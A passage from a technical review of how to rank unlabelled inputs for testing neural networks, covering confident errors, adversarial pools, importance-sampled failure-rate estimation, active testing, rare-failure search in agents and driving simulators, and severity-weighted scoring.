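The 39.80% is harder to interpret. The more accurate digit network made 113 errors on its 10,000 original test images, and DeepGini found 95% of them, or about 107, with 1,000 labels. Adding 1,000 confident errors raised the maximum number of errors that could be found with 1,000 labels from 113 to 1,000. If DeepGini still found the same 107, its coverage would fall to 0.11, which is the published figure. On CIFAR-100, where both networks already made more than 1,000 errors, DeepGini's coverage didn't change, because it kept finding the old errors even though it missed the new ones.

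The average also depends on inconsistent baselines. For MCP and TestRank, it uses original scores of 0.93 and 0.76, but the paper's other tables give 0.47 and 0.25. With these lower scores, the average fall would be about 26%.

The last column of the table is more informative. DeepGini and maximum softmax could hardly have scored above zero, since the search had selected images for high confidence. But PRIMA and Monte Carlo dropout alter the network and still found fewer of these errors than random selection did. TestRank's average of 0.14 comes mostly from one network trained on house numbers, where it scored 0.87. It averaged 0.06 on the other nine networks.

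The DSA results are probably unreliable. DSA compares each test input with the training data, so adding other test inputs can't change that input's score. On one CIFAR-100 network, only a tenth of the added errors reached the top 1,000, so the original images should have filled the other 900 or so places in their old order. Coverage should have stayed near 0.74, but the paper reports 0.34. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added images changed the distances between the test and training data, which can't happen under the standard definition.

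They also retrained the networks on the selected images. They split each pool in half, selected images from one half and measured accuracy on the other. With DeepGini's selections, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points for the original pools, 2.3 for those with confident errors and only 0.3 for those with uncertain images. On the pools with uncertain images, DSA, PRIMA and TestRank did worse than random selection, and accuracy fell in 48 of the 80 cases across all eight methods. (The paper's count of 55 includes seven cases of random selection.)

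This result doesn't show that training on uncertain images is harmful in general. The original network had classified all the added uncertain images correctly, but only just, and half of them were in the data used to measure accuracy. Almost any change to the network could turn some of those correct answers into errors. Even retraining on randomly selected images lowered accuracy by about 1 point.

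The bred images may also differ from natural confident errors. Hu and colleagues limited how much each pixel could change, allowing ten times as much change for digits as for the other images, but they don't report asking people whether the images were still recognizable. Confident errors were also far more common in the experiment than in the original data. DeepGini's first 1,000 choices missed only about six of the digit network's 113 natural errors, and the researchers added 1,000 errors designed to escape it. The experiment shows that current methods can miss confident errors, but not how many a tester should expect in an ordinary pool.

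### Why adversarial pools give opposite results

DeepGini looked excellent on the adversarial images in its original study because, as Weiss and Tonella pointed out, most attacks stop as soon as the prediction changes, which leaves the output uncertain. If an attack on a photograph of a dog instead continues until the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, the DeepGini score falls to 0.02 and the image ranks near the bottom.

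Weiss and Tonella also objected that adversarial images don't represent realistic inputs, because attackers design them around the network's calculations. The same objection applies to Hu and colleagues' bred images, although DeepGini performs badly on these.

In 2026, Li and colleagues tested DuFP, which adds a score for atypical inputs, on pools that were half natural and half attacked. They used five attacks on images and two on text. The table gives the APFD, in per cent, for DuFP, for DeepGini, and for basic neuron coverage under the total method.

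| Pool | DeepGini | DuFP | Neuron coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clothing | 51.6 | 66.8 | 63.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.6 | 55.6 | 54.9 |
| House numbers | 50.3 | 65.8 | 69.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 67.1 |
| News articles | 75.8 | 76.5 | 42.7 |
| Encyclopedia entries | 82.7 | 84.7 | 25.4 |

DeepGini was hardly better than chance on the first three pools. Some of the attacks, such as projected gradient descent, can keep pushing an image towards a wrong class after the prediction has changed. The pools may therefore have contained both uncertain errors, which DeepGini ranks near the top, and confident errors, which it ranks near the bottom. The paper doesn't give separate results for each attack.

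The higher scores in the other three pools partly reflect the APFD ceiling. If every attack had succeeded, at least half of each pool would have been errors, and no ranking could have scored above 75. DuFP scored 85.1 on ImageNet-100, which is possible only if the network misclassified less than 30% of the pool. Since the network also makes errors on natural images, at most about half of the attacks can have succeeded.

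The text attacks replace words only until the prediction changes, which would leave many outputs uncertain and easy for DeepGini to find. This can't explain DeepGini's good results on ImageNet-100, where the researchers used the same attacks as on the other image datasets. Those attacks may have been weaker on the ImageNet-100 network.

Neuron coverage scored highest of the rankings tested on the attacked house numbers, but it scored almost as high on the clean ones. On clothing, its APFD (average percentage of faults detected) rose from 31.9 for clean images to 63.5 for the attacked pool. The errors can therefore shift from one end of its ranking to the other even when the network stays the same.

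### Three ways to recover confident errors

One remedy is to add a score for atypical inputs, as DuFP does. This can find confident errors that look unusual for their predicted class. If the attacks on clothing all succeeded, DuFP's APFD of 66.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.86, compared with 0.53 for DeepGini. But such a score can't find a white dog whose activation trace lies among those of white cats. The search by Lakkaraju and colleagues can find more of these dogs after one has been labeled, if the features it uses separate them from the cats.

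Another remedy is to compare several models. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* does this with saved copies of one network. Separately trained networks can also expose an error that depends on the random elements of training. If one network gives the white dog a score of 0.99 for "cat" and four others give it 0.99 for "dog", the disagreement is obvious even though every output is confident. But if all five were trained on the same photographs of black dogs, they may all classify it as a cat. Networks trained on data from different sources are more useful, though the same kinds of images can still be missing from all of the data.

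A tester can also reserve part of the labelling budget for random inputs. Random selection doesn't depend on any signal from the network, so every confident error in the pool could be selected. Suppose a tester with 1,000 labels checks the first 800 inputs in a ranking of 10,000 and a random 200 of the other 9,200. If 1% of those 9,200 are errors, the random part finds two on average and has an 87% chance of finding at least one. The tester gives up checking all the inputs ranked from 801 to 1,000 to do this, and if 30% of them are wrong, misses about 60 ordinary errors.

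The random part also shows whether the network is overconfident. If its average confidence on those 200 inputs is 0.99, the tester should expect about two errors. If the tester finds ten, Maurer and Bennette's ratio is 5, and the tester could then label more inputs like those ten.

Random checks are unlikely to find a particular small group of errors. If only five of the 9,200 remaining inputs are dangerous errors, 200 random labels have about a 10% chance of including any of them. If the pool contains no white dogs, labelling every photograph in it won't reveal that the network classifies them as cats. Someone has to find a picture of one elsewhere, as the players in *Beat the Machine* did with web pages.

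## Rare failures and the estimation of their rate

If a failure occurs once in a million inputs, the probability that a pool of 100,000 inputs from ordinary use contains an example is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)<sup>100,000</sup>, or about 9.5%. If the pool contains none, a tester could label all of it without seeing the failure, so ranking the inputs would not help. The pool would need about three million inputs for a 95% chance of containing an example. Unlabelled inputs are often easy to collect, so some testers can gather that many, but they can't label them all and so depend on a good ranking.

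In a pool that large, common errors crowd out the rare ones. Suppose a network gets 50,000 of a million inputs wrong and 10 of those errors are dangerous. A perfect ranking of mispredictions puts all 50,000 first, but if it treats all errors alike, the 10 dangerous ones are scattered among them at random. A tester who labels the first 1,000 inputs finds 1,000 × 10/50,000 = 0.2 dangerous errors on average, compared with 0.01 for 1,000 random labels. The tester finds the first dangerous error after about 4,500 labels on average, compared with about 91,000 in a random order.

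The ranking is 20 times better than random selection because 5% of the pool are mispredictions, and 1/0.05 = 20. If *m* is the share of mispredictions, a ranking that treats all errors alike can find dangerous ones at most 1/*m* times as fast as random selection. This limit matters less for accurate networks. If the network made only 1,000 errors in the million inputs, 10 of them dangerous, labeling the first 1,000 inputs would reveal all 10. To beat 1/*m*, a ranking has to separate dangerous errors from other errors, for instance by weighting inputs by the harm an error would do. If the dangerous errors are the ones made with the highest confidence, an uncertainty ranking does much worse than 1/*m*.

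The usual scores barely change when a ranking puts a few dangerous errors last. Moving a share *s* of the mispredictions from the top of a perfect ranking to the end lowers the AUC by exactly *s* and the APFD by slightly less. For 10 of 50,000 mispredictions, *s* is 0.0002, and the change shrinks further as dangerous errors become rarer.

### Estimating a failure rate from ranked inputs

A tester who has labelled the top-ranked inputs may also want to know how often the network fails overall. If the ranking works, the share of errors among those inputs is far higher than the overall failure rate, so it is a poor estimate of that rate.

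Zhang and colleagues measured the size of this mistake by comparing the network's accuracy on the 50 to 200 inputs each method selected with its accuracy on the whole pool. The table shows the average difference across their 22 classification settings.

| Method | Average error of the estimate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Random selection | 1.97 |
| Geometric diversity | 2.19 |
| DeepEST | 22.68 |
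| DeepGini | 35.87 |
| DSA | 73.07 |

DSA selected only errors from the 2019 Android apps, so the estimated accuracy was 0% for a network that is right on 96% of the pool. The mistake can also make the estimate too high. For one classifier of film reviews, the inputs with the highest neuron coverage gave an estimated accuracy of about 99%, but the true accuracy was 85.5%.

The score is a poor guide when failures are rare, even though random selection scores best in the table. One of the Android networks is wrong on 0.77% of its pool, and estimates of its accuracy from random selection were off by 0.71 points on average. A tester who labelled nothing and reported an accuracy of 100% would have been off by 0.77 points. Both errors are tiny in absolute terms, but a developer could not learn from either estimate whether the network fails once in a hundred inputs or once in ten thousand.

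The figure for DeepEST is surprising, because DeepEST was designed to estimate accuracy as well as to find errors. It selects likely errors more often and then corrects for this with weights, but Zhang and colleagues appear to have left out the weights. On one film review network, about 42% of the inputs DeepEST selected were errors, while the true error rate was 14.5%. That 27-point difference is close to the 29.3 points they report, so the 22.68 in the table probably measures the uncorrected share of errors.

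### Correcting for unequal chances

A tester can find many errors and still estimate their rate by selecting inputs at random with unequal but known probabilities. Suppose a network has low confidence on 100 inputs in a pool of 1,000 and high confidence on the other 900. It gets 40 of the low-confidence inputs and 9 of the high-confidence ones wrong, so its error rate on the pool is 4.9%.

The tester labels 50 random inputs from each group and finds, on average, 20 errors among the uncertain inputs and 0.5 among the confident ones. The raw error rate is 20.5%, about four times too high. To correct it, the tester counts each uncertain input as 2 inputs, because it had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, and each confident input as 18, because it had a 1 in 18 chance. The corrected total is 20 × 2 + 0.5 × 18 = 49 errors in 1,000 inputs, which gives the true rate of 4.9%.

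This estimate also varies less from sample to sample than one from 100 random labels, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points instead of 2, and the tester finds four times as many errors. Weighting cannot correct an estimate based only on the top of a ranking. If the tester labels just the 100 uncertain inputs, the other 900 have no chance of selection, so no weight can account for the nine errors among them.

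Finding the most errors and getting the best estimate require different splits of the labels. Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics, divides the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of its outcomes. In the example, it gives 35 labels to the uncertain group and 65 to the confident one. The standard deviation of the estimate falls slightly, from 1.33 to 1.26 points, but the tester finds about 15 errors instead of 20.5. The tester also has to guess each group's standard deviation, because it depends on the missing labels.

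The chances can also differ from input to input. If the tester makes *n* draws from a pool of *N* inputs, and π<sub>i</sub> is the chance that any one draw picks input *i*, then

estimated error rate = (1 / (*n* × *N*)) × Σ *z*<sub>i</sub> / π<sub>i</sub>

where the sum runs over the draws and *z*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. This is right on average because an input contributes *z*<sub>i</sub>/π<sub>i</sub> with probability π<sub>i</sub>, and the two π<sub>i</sub> cancel. Statisticians call the method importance sampling.

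A single confident error can still make the estimate far too high. Suppose each input's chance of selection is proportional to 1 − confidence, which averages 0.1 over the pool. An input with a confidence of 0.999 then has a hundredth of the average chance. If it is drawn and turns out to be an error, it counts as 100 errors, which in a sample of 200 raises the estimated error rate by 50 percentage points. Most samples contain no such error, so their estimates are a little too low.

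Testers can limit how much one error adds to the estimated failure rate by drawing some inputs uniformly at random. If a fifth of 200 draws are uniform, every input has at least a fifth of the average chance of being drawn, so one error can add at most 5/200, or 2.5 percentage points.

### DeepEST and DeepSample

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, introduced DeepEST, which changes the chances after every label. It works as follows.

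1. Pick the first input uniformly at random and label it.
2. For each later pick, choose uniformly at random with a probability of 20%. Otherwise, look at the inputs selected so far. If any of them seemed suspicious, for instance because the network's confidence was below 0.7, favour the remaining inputs that look most suspicious.
3. Record the chance *q* that the new input had of being picked at this step.
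4. Estimate the number of errors in the pool as those already found, plus 1/*q* if the new input is an error. Divide by the size of the pool.
5. Average these estimates over all the steps.

If a tester has found 3 errors in a pool of 10,000 inputs, and the next input picked had a 1 in 500 chance of selection, the estimated error rate for that step depends heavily on the result. It is (3 + 500)/10,000, or about 5%, if the network gets the input wrong, and 3/10,000, or 0.03%, if the network gets it right. Single-step estimates are therefore almost useless, but their average is much better.

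The researchers drew 200 inputs for each of five networks and repeated this 30 times. The table shows the results for two versions of DeepEST, one that uses only confidence to measure how suspicious an input is and one that combines confidence with DSA. Precision is one divided by the average squared error of the estimate, so a relative precision above 1 means DeepEST estimated accuracy better than random selection did.

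| Network | Accuracy | Errors found: random | Errors found: confidence | Errors found: combined | Relative precision: confidence | Relative precision: combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, ConvNet5 | 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.81 | 7.9 |
| Digits, LeNet5 | 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.63 | 16.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet12 | 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.63 | 2.8 |
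| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

Even the confidence version, which found the most errors, was less precise than random selection on all five networks. With only 30 repetitions, ratios between about 0.5 and 2 could easily be due to chance, but ratios of 0.14 and 0.30 probably aren't. The combined version found fewer errors but gave clearly better estimates on both digit networks.

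According to the paper's abstract, DeepEST detects 5 to 30 times more mispredictions than existing sampling methods. On the two least accurate networks, however, the confidence version found less than three times as many as random selection. The CIFAR-100 network is wrong on 29.5% of its inputs, so under the 1/*m* limit no method could have found more than 3.4 times as many errors as random selection.

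*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared DeepEST with seven other sampling schemes, five of them new, on nine classifiers and two steering networks. One of the new schemes draws inputs with probability proportional to a suspicion score, such as 1 − confidence. With 200 labels and the confidence-based score, it found 69.8 errors per digit network, compared with 80.5 for DeepEST and 14.6 for random selection.

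DeepEST found the most errors in seven of nine combinations of image collection and suspicion score, but it was never among the three best schemes for estimating accuracy. The best scheme for estimating accuracy sorts the inputs into ten groups by score and applies Neyman allocation, using the spread of scores in each group as a guess at the spread of outcomes. It was in the top three in 22 of 24 comparisons, while plain random selection was in the top three in 12.

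In these experiments too, errors that the network made with high confidence disrupted one of the new schemes. The scheme draws a group with a probability that depends on the group's total suspicion score, then draws an input at random from that group. Its estimates jumped whenever it drew one of these errors. For some networks, its estimates were more accurate with 50 labels than with 800.

Whether a tester must give up good estimates to find more errors may depend on the task. In *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026) repeated this kind of comparison on 17 language models fine-tuned to classify program code, for instance as vulnerable or safe. They found no systematic conflict between the two aims when they used statistical sampling schemes. Uncertainty scores worked well for finding failures early, and scores based on the models' internal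 activity were more reliable for estimating accuracy.

### Active testing

A score from the network under test has the same blind spots as the network. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a second model, called a surrogate, to choose which inputs to label. The goal is to estimate the network's average loss, where loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is.

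If testers could draw inputs with probability exactly proportional to their losses, one label would give the average loss without error. They can't, because an input's loss depends on its label, so they use the surrogate to predict the loss. The surrogate estimates the probability of each class for an input, and testers use those estimates to calculate the network's expected loss on that input. They can retrain the surrogate as new labels arrive.

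Since nobody labels the same input twice, the weights have to account for the shrinking pool. For the *m*-th of *M* labels from a pool of *N*, the weight is

*v*<sub>m</sub> = 1 + ((*N* − *M*) / (*N* − *m*)) × (1 / ((*N* − *m* + 1) × *q*) − 1)

where *q* is the chance that this input had of being picked at that step. The estimate is the average of weight times loss. If all the remaining inputs have equal chances, *q* is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and the weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, a first input with five times the average chance gets a weight of 0.28, and one with a fifth of the average chance gets 4.6.

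The choice of surrogate made a large difference. For a network trained on only 250 clothing images, Kossen and colleagues first used the network's own uncertainty to set each input's chance of selection, and the estimates were worse than with random selection. A random forest, a much simpler model that combines many decision trees, gave the best estimates. Its mistakes differed from the network's, so its predictions could differ from those the network made confidently. On CIFAR-100, the network's own uncertainty understated the loss of some errors by orders of magnitude, and a group of separately trained networks detected most of those errors.

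With such groups as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection on clothing and CIFAR-10 images, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. These reductions are useful for estimating average performance, but for a failure that occurs once in a million inputs, a tester would still have to label hundreds of thousands of inputs even with a fourfold reduction.

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) adds cheap labels from another model. Suppose a large image model labels the whole pool, and the network under test is wrong on 6% of inputs according to those labels. People then label a small sample and find that, on average and after weighting, the image model's labels overstate the error rate by 1.1 points. The corrected estimate is 4.9%. The sample has to measure only the difference between the losses computed from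 the image model's labels and the true losses. If the image model's labels are good, this difference varies less than the true losses do.

How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between the weighted sample averages of the approximate and the true losses. With the best size of correction, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of what it was, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts it to 36%. A full correction, as in the example, can increase the variance if the correlation is below about 0.5, and the researchers suggest half the correction as safer. Their method gave better estimates than earlier methods on image classification and on predicting quantities from tabular data. But if the large image model makes the same confident mistake as the network, its labels imply no error, and nothing directs the tester to that input.

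*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) and *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extend active testing to language models. Both estimate the average loss over a pool of test inputs. A one-in-a-million failure contributes almost nothing to that average unless its loss is enormous.

### When no failure turns up

Small random samples often contain no failures. When Guerriero and colleagues tested the 99.1% accurate digit network with small samples, 18 of 30 random samples contained no errors, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%. This is about the expected number, since the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 50 is 0.9905<sup>50</sup>, or 0.62.

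The rule of three gives the failure rates that are still plausible after a test finds no failures. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent random trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 50 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

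The rule requires random inputs from the conditions in which people will use the network. It doesn't apply to the top 3,000 inputs of a ranking, even if the network handles all of them correctly, because the ranking may put some kinds of failure last. It also doesn't apply after a distribution shift, such as from photographs taken in summer to photographs taken in snow.

### Learning from weaker agents

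The strongest case for using prioritization to find rare catastrophes comes from Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They tested two agents, programs that act over many steps, in simulations where one drove a car and the other controlled a humanoid body. The usual way to evaluate such an agent is to run it from random starting conditions and count the failures. If an agent fails once in 110,000 runs, a tester needs more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, as the rule of three also implies. The researchers found that random testing could use as much computing power as the agent's whole training and still miss the failures.

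A program that predicts failures needs examples of failure to learn from, and a good agent produces almost none. But earlier versions of the same agent fail much more often, and developers already have records of those failures from training. The method uses these records in four steps.

1. Collect runs of the earlier, weaker versions, with their starting conditions and whether each run ended in a catastrophe.
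2. Train a network to predict the chance of a catastrophe from the starting conditions.
3. To find a failure, generate many starting conditions, score them with the predictor, and run the final agent on the ones with the highest scores.
4. To estimate the failure rate, draw starting conditions at random with higher chances for those with higher scores, and reweight the results.

In the median case, this method found a failure with 198 times fewer runs than random testing for the driving agent and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. Estimating the failure rate took 14 times fewer runs in one simulation and 34 times fewer in the other. The savings are smaller for estimation because a tester who wants an example can stop at the first failure, but an estimate also has to account for failures in conditions that the predictor rates as safe.

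This method avoids two of the limits of ranking a fixed pool. A simulator can generate new conditions indefinitely, and scoring a condition takes much less compute than running the agent in it, so the candidates can include a one-in-a-million failure. Because the predictor learns only from catastrophes, minor errors don't displace them in the ranking.

The method assumes, as the researchers state, that weaker agents fail in ways related to the final agent's failures. This is plausible for a driving agent that used to leave the road on most sharp bends and now does so only on the sharpest. But the assumption could fail if the final agent has mastered every bend and now crashes only when a long shadow crosses a straight road. The weaker versions may have crashed on bends so often that the predictor learned nothing about shadows. It would then prioritize sharp bends, where the final agent no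 longer fails.

The reweighted estimate is correct on average as long as every condition has some chance of being selected. But most samples would contain no shadow crashes, so the tester would get an estimate that is too low but looks precise. A tester can partly check whether the predictor will work on the final agent by training it on versions from the first half of training and measuring how well it predicts failures in the second half. If it does badly there, the tester has little reason to trust it on the final agent.

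### Searching a driving simulator

Adaptive stress testing, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, needs no weaker versions. A search program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and learns by trial and error to cause a failure. It gets a reward for coming close to a collision and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance, usually in proportion to the negative logarithm of its probability.

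The penalty matters because almost any car will hit a pedestrian who jumps in front of it at the last moment. The search favors a crash that requires one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 10,000 over a crash that requires three independent disturbances with a probability of 1% each, since the combined probability of those three is one in a million. The search also doesn't need access to the internals of the system under test. Researchers have trained an agent in a similar way to make a vehicle-following system crash, without any knowledge of how the system works.

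Such a search finds a plausible way to fail but doesn't estimate the failure rate. One car might have a single crash scenario with a probability of one in a million per trip, while another has a thousand scenarios that together cause one crash in every thousand trips. The search could return the same scenario for both cars.

Accelerated simulation can estimate the rate of rare failures. With importance sampling, an engineer might make other cars cut in 100 times as often as they do in real traffic, and count each resulting crash as a hundredth of a crash. Another technique, splitting, divides a rare event into less rare steps. Suppose another car comes within 5 metres in 1% of simulated trips, within 1 metre in 1% of those, and collides in 1% of those. The collision rate is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. An engineer can estimate the probability of each step with 1,000 runs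 by restarting the simulation from saved near misses. Those 3,000 runs would produce about ten events at each step, whereas 3,000 ordinary trips would almost certainly produce no collisions.

Splitting works well when near misses lead gradually to collisions. It helps less with a car that drives perfectly until it meets a plain grey trailer and then doesn't brake, because close calls with other vehicles don't bring a simulated run any closer to that crash. If the simulator contains no such trailer, the estimated rate of these crashes will be zero however many runs the engineer does.

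## Severe failures and the behaviour of the whole system

A car will brake and steer much the same if its driving network mistakes a hatchback for a saloon, but someone may die if the network mistakes a pedestrian for empty road. An uncertainty score does not distinguish between these errors, because it estimates only how likely the network is to be wrong.

### Weighting errors by harm

A risk-weighted ranking multiplies the chance of each possible error by its cost. If the network predicts class *k* for an input, the score is

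risk = Σ *P*<sub>c</sub> × cost(*c*, *k*)

where the sum runs over the classes, *P*<sub>c</sub> is the estimated chance that *c* is the true class, and cost(*c*, *k*) is the harm done by predicting *k* when the truth is *c*. A correct prediction costs nothing. *Cost Sensitive Learning of Deep Feature Representations from Imbalanced Data* (2015) uses this kind of expected risk to decide which class a network should predict. A tester can use it to decide which predictions to check.

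| Image | Predicted class | Other possible class | Cost if wrong | DeepGini | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | hatchback, 0.55 | saloon, 0.45 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| B | empty road, 0.95 | pedestrian, 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.095 | 50 |

DeepGini ranks input A, where the network might confuse two types of car, above input B, where it might miss a pedestrian, because the network is nine times as likely to be wrong about A. The risk score ranks B first as long as missing a pedestrian is more than nine times as bad as confusing two types of car.

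The tester doesn't know the true class, so the formula averages over all the classes, usually with the softmax scores as their probabilities. This makes the resulting ranking more sensitive to overconfidence than an ordinary one. Suppose missing a pedestrian has a severity of 100, which makes B's risk 5. Doubling the raw numbers behind both outputs leaves the predictions and the DeepGini order unchanged, but B's risk falls to 0.28 and A's only to 0.40, so A now ranks above B.

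The problem is worse when the network misses a pedestrian confidently. If it gives "pedestrian" a score of 0.00001, even a cost of 1,000 produces a risk of only 0.01. The cost would have to exceed 45,000 to put this image ahead of A, and costs that high would rank the images almost entirely by their pedestrian scores. A better remedy is to take the probabilities from a second model, as in active testing.

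### Where the costs come from

*No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) bases the penalty for each error on a class hierarchy, so confusing two similar classes gets a smaller penalty than confusing two distant ones. This is convenient when there are thousands of classes, but similarity doesn't reliably indicate how harmful an error is. For example, a plastic bag and a pigeon are far apart in most hierarchies, but a car can usually treat them the same way.

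In driving, how serious a failure is also depends on the situation. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) scores object detectors, networks that find and label objects in a scene, by giving more weight to critical objects, those whose distance, orientation and relative speed make them likely to affect the car. The paper compares nine detectors on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. In several settings, the detectors that led the usual ranking were not the best by this measure.

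*A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) uses similar scores in training, so that errors on pedestrians at risk count for more. The two detectors it tested then missed fewer pedestrians in the critical zone. But a tester can't apply either method directly to an unlabelled pool, because a detector gives no position or speed for a pedestrian it has missed. The tester would need another source, such as radar, to calculate how serious the miss was.

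*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) avoids the problem with a much simpler measure of severity. It trains a model to predict whether a detector will miss any person in an image, and ignores errors on all other classes. A tester who ranked a pool by this prediction would favour images where the detector misses people over images where it confuses types of car. However, a person on a distant pavement would count as much as one directly in front of the car, and a missed lorry would not count at all.

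### Scoring a ranking by severity

Five searches of the preprint server arXiv and one web search in December 2026 found no method for prioritizing neural network tests that weights inputs by harm. The searches were for prioritization weighted by severity, risk or cost. Recent ranking papers, including those by Li and colleagues and *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, still count every misclassified input as one fault. A broader search might find exceptions, especially inside companies that don't publish their methods.

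Testers of ordinary software raised the issue 25 years ago. Elbaum and Malishevsky (2001), in *Incorporating Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities into Test Case Prioritization*, objected that APFD applies only when all tests cost the same and all faults are equally severe, and proposed a measure that allows both to vary. If every label costs the same and misprediction *i* has severity *w*<sub>i</sub>, a weighted APFD is

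1 − Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> / (*N* × Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>) + 1 / (2*N*)

When all severities are equal, weighted APFD is the same as ordinary APFD. The earlier ranking that put five dangerous mispredictions last, behind 995 ordinary ones and 9,000 correct predictions, still had an ordinary APFD of 0.9455. If each dangerous misprediction has a severity of 1,000 and each ordinary one a severity of 1, that ranking's weighted APFD is 0.16, while a ranking that put the five dangerous ones first would score 0.99.

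Choosing a severity weight of 1,000 instead of 100 is hard to justify. *Prioritization of Test Cases with Varying Test Costs and Fault Severities*, a study of smart TV apps, avoids the choice by computing a separate score for each severity class. It compares rankings on the most severe class first and uses the less severe classes only to break ties. This suits an evaluator who considers one missed pedestrian worse than any number of misclassified hatchbacks, but it also lets a tiny gain in the top class outweigh any loss below it. The study used severity only for scoring, and ordered the tests by how long they took to run.

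Test prioritization for physical systems comes closer to ranking tests by harm. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier work that orders a satellite's acceptance tests by the risk of hardware damage they can expose. *Test Case Prioritization for Automated Driving Systems* (Karlsson, 2019) uses a cost-weighted APFD to score an ordering of driving tests.

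### From a wrong output to a crash

PRIMA's trial on driving models and the Hyundai study both evaluated the network's outputs rather than the car's resulting behaviour. A car may stay on the road despite a large output error but leave it because of many small ones.

At 30 km/h a car covers 8.3 metres a second. If its network receives 20 images a second and steers 20° off course on one of them, the car moves at most about 14 centimetres sideways before the next image lets the network correct the error. If the network instead steers 1° too far to the right on every image, the car drifts by 15 centimetres a second and is a metre off its line after about seven seconds. A ranking by size of error would put the harmless 20° image first and the 1° images near the bottom.

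Networks with the same average absolute error can drive differently. One that alternates between steering 1° too far right and 1° too far left stays on its line, but one that always steers 1° too far right drifts off it. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) concludes that errors on a fixed test set are a poor guide to driving performance, because testers can't trace in advance how small errors will lead to a failure.

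Drifting also changes the images the network receives next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that every scene a driver meets follows from the driver's earlier actions, including errors. A car that has drifted towards the kerb receives images taken near the kerb, which are rare in recordings of good human driving. A pool made from such recordings may therefore lack the images on which the network fails.

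### Recorded images and simulators

Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how often offline and online tests disagree. They generated 90 scenarios in a driving simulator with varied roads, traffic and weather. They first tested three steering networks offline, on image sequences with known correct steering angles, and failed a network if its average error was 2.5° or more. Then they tested the networks online by letting each one steer through the same scenarios, and failed it if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane.

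| Network | Failures while steering, out of 90 | Also failed on recorded images | Failed only on recorded images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 1 |

The recorded images revealed only 74 of the 224 failures. In one scenario the error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. When the recorded images did indicate a failure, the car nearly always failed too, but much of this agreement would be expected by chance because the cars failed in 83% of all runs.

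Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as straight roads or rain, under which testing on recorded images could replace testing in simulation. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting when the two tests would agree was right 71% of the time. They concluded that testing on recorded images couldn't reduce the amount of simulation needed.

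In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) attributed much of the disagreement to averaging. If a network is off by 0.5° for 57 seconds and by 12° for the last three seconds before the car leaves the road, its average error is about 1.1°, which passes the 2.5° test. The angles treated as correct were also unreliable, because they came from an autopilot that had followed a different path and encountered different images.

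They repeated the comparison with a model car on an 11-metre track and with a simulated copy of it. For each of two networks they used 18 normal drives and 18 drives in which fog, noise or another image corruption led the car off the track. They measured the error only over the three seconds before each failure, and used the angle from the most similar training image as the correct one. The two kinds of test now agreed in 94% and 100% of the simulated drives, and in 83% and 86% of the physical ones. When they averaged the error over the whole simulated drive, as in the original study, they missed 11 of the 18 failures for one network and 9 for the other.

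This shows that the network usually makes large errors just before a crash, but not that a tester could have found them in advance. The images came from the failed drives, and choosing the right three seconds requires knowing when the car left the track. A tester with an ordinary pool of recordings doesn't know which drives failed or when. The most useful lesson for prioritization is to score short stretches of driving rather than whole drives.

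Some errors on the physical car were also harmless. One network made large errors on four of its 18 normal drives without leaving the track. On one bend it steered fully to the right where the human driver had steered moderately, and on another it began to turn a few images earlier than the human had.

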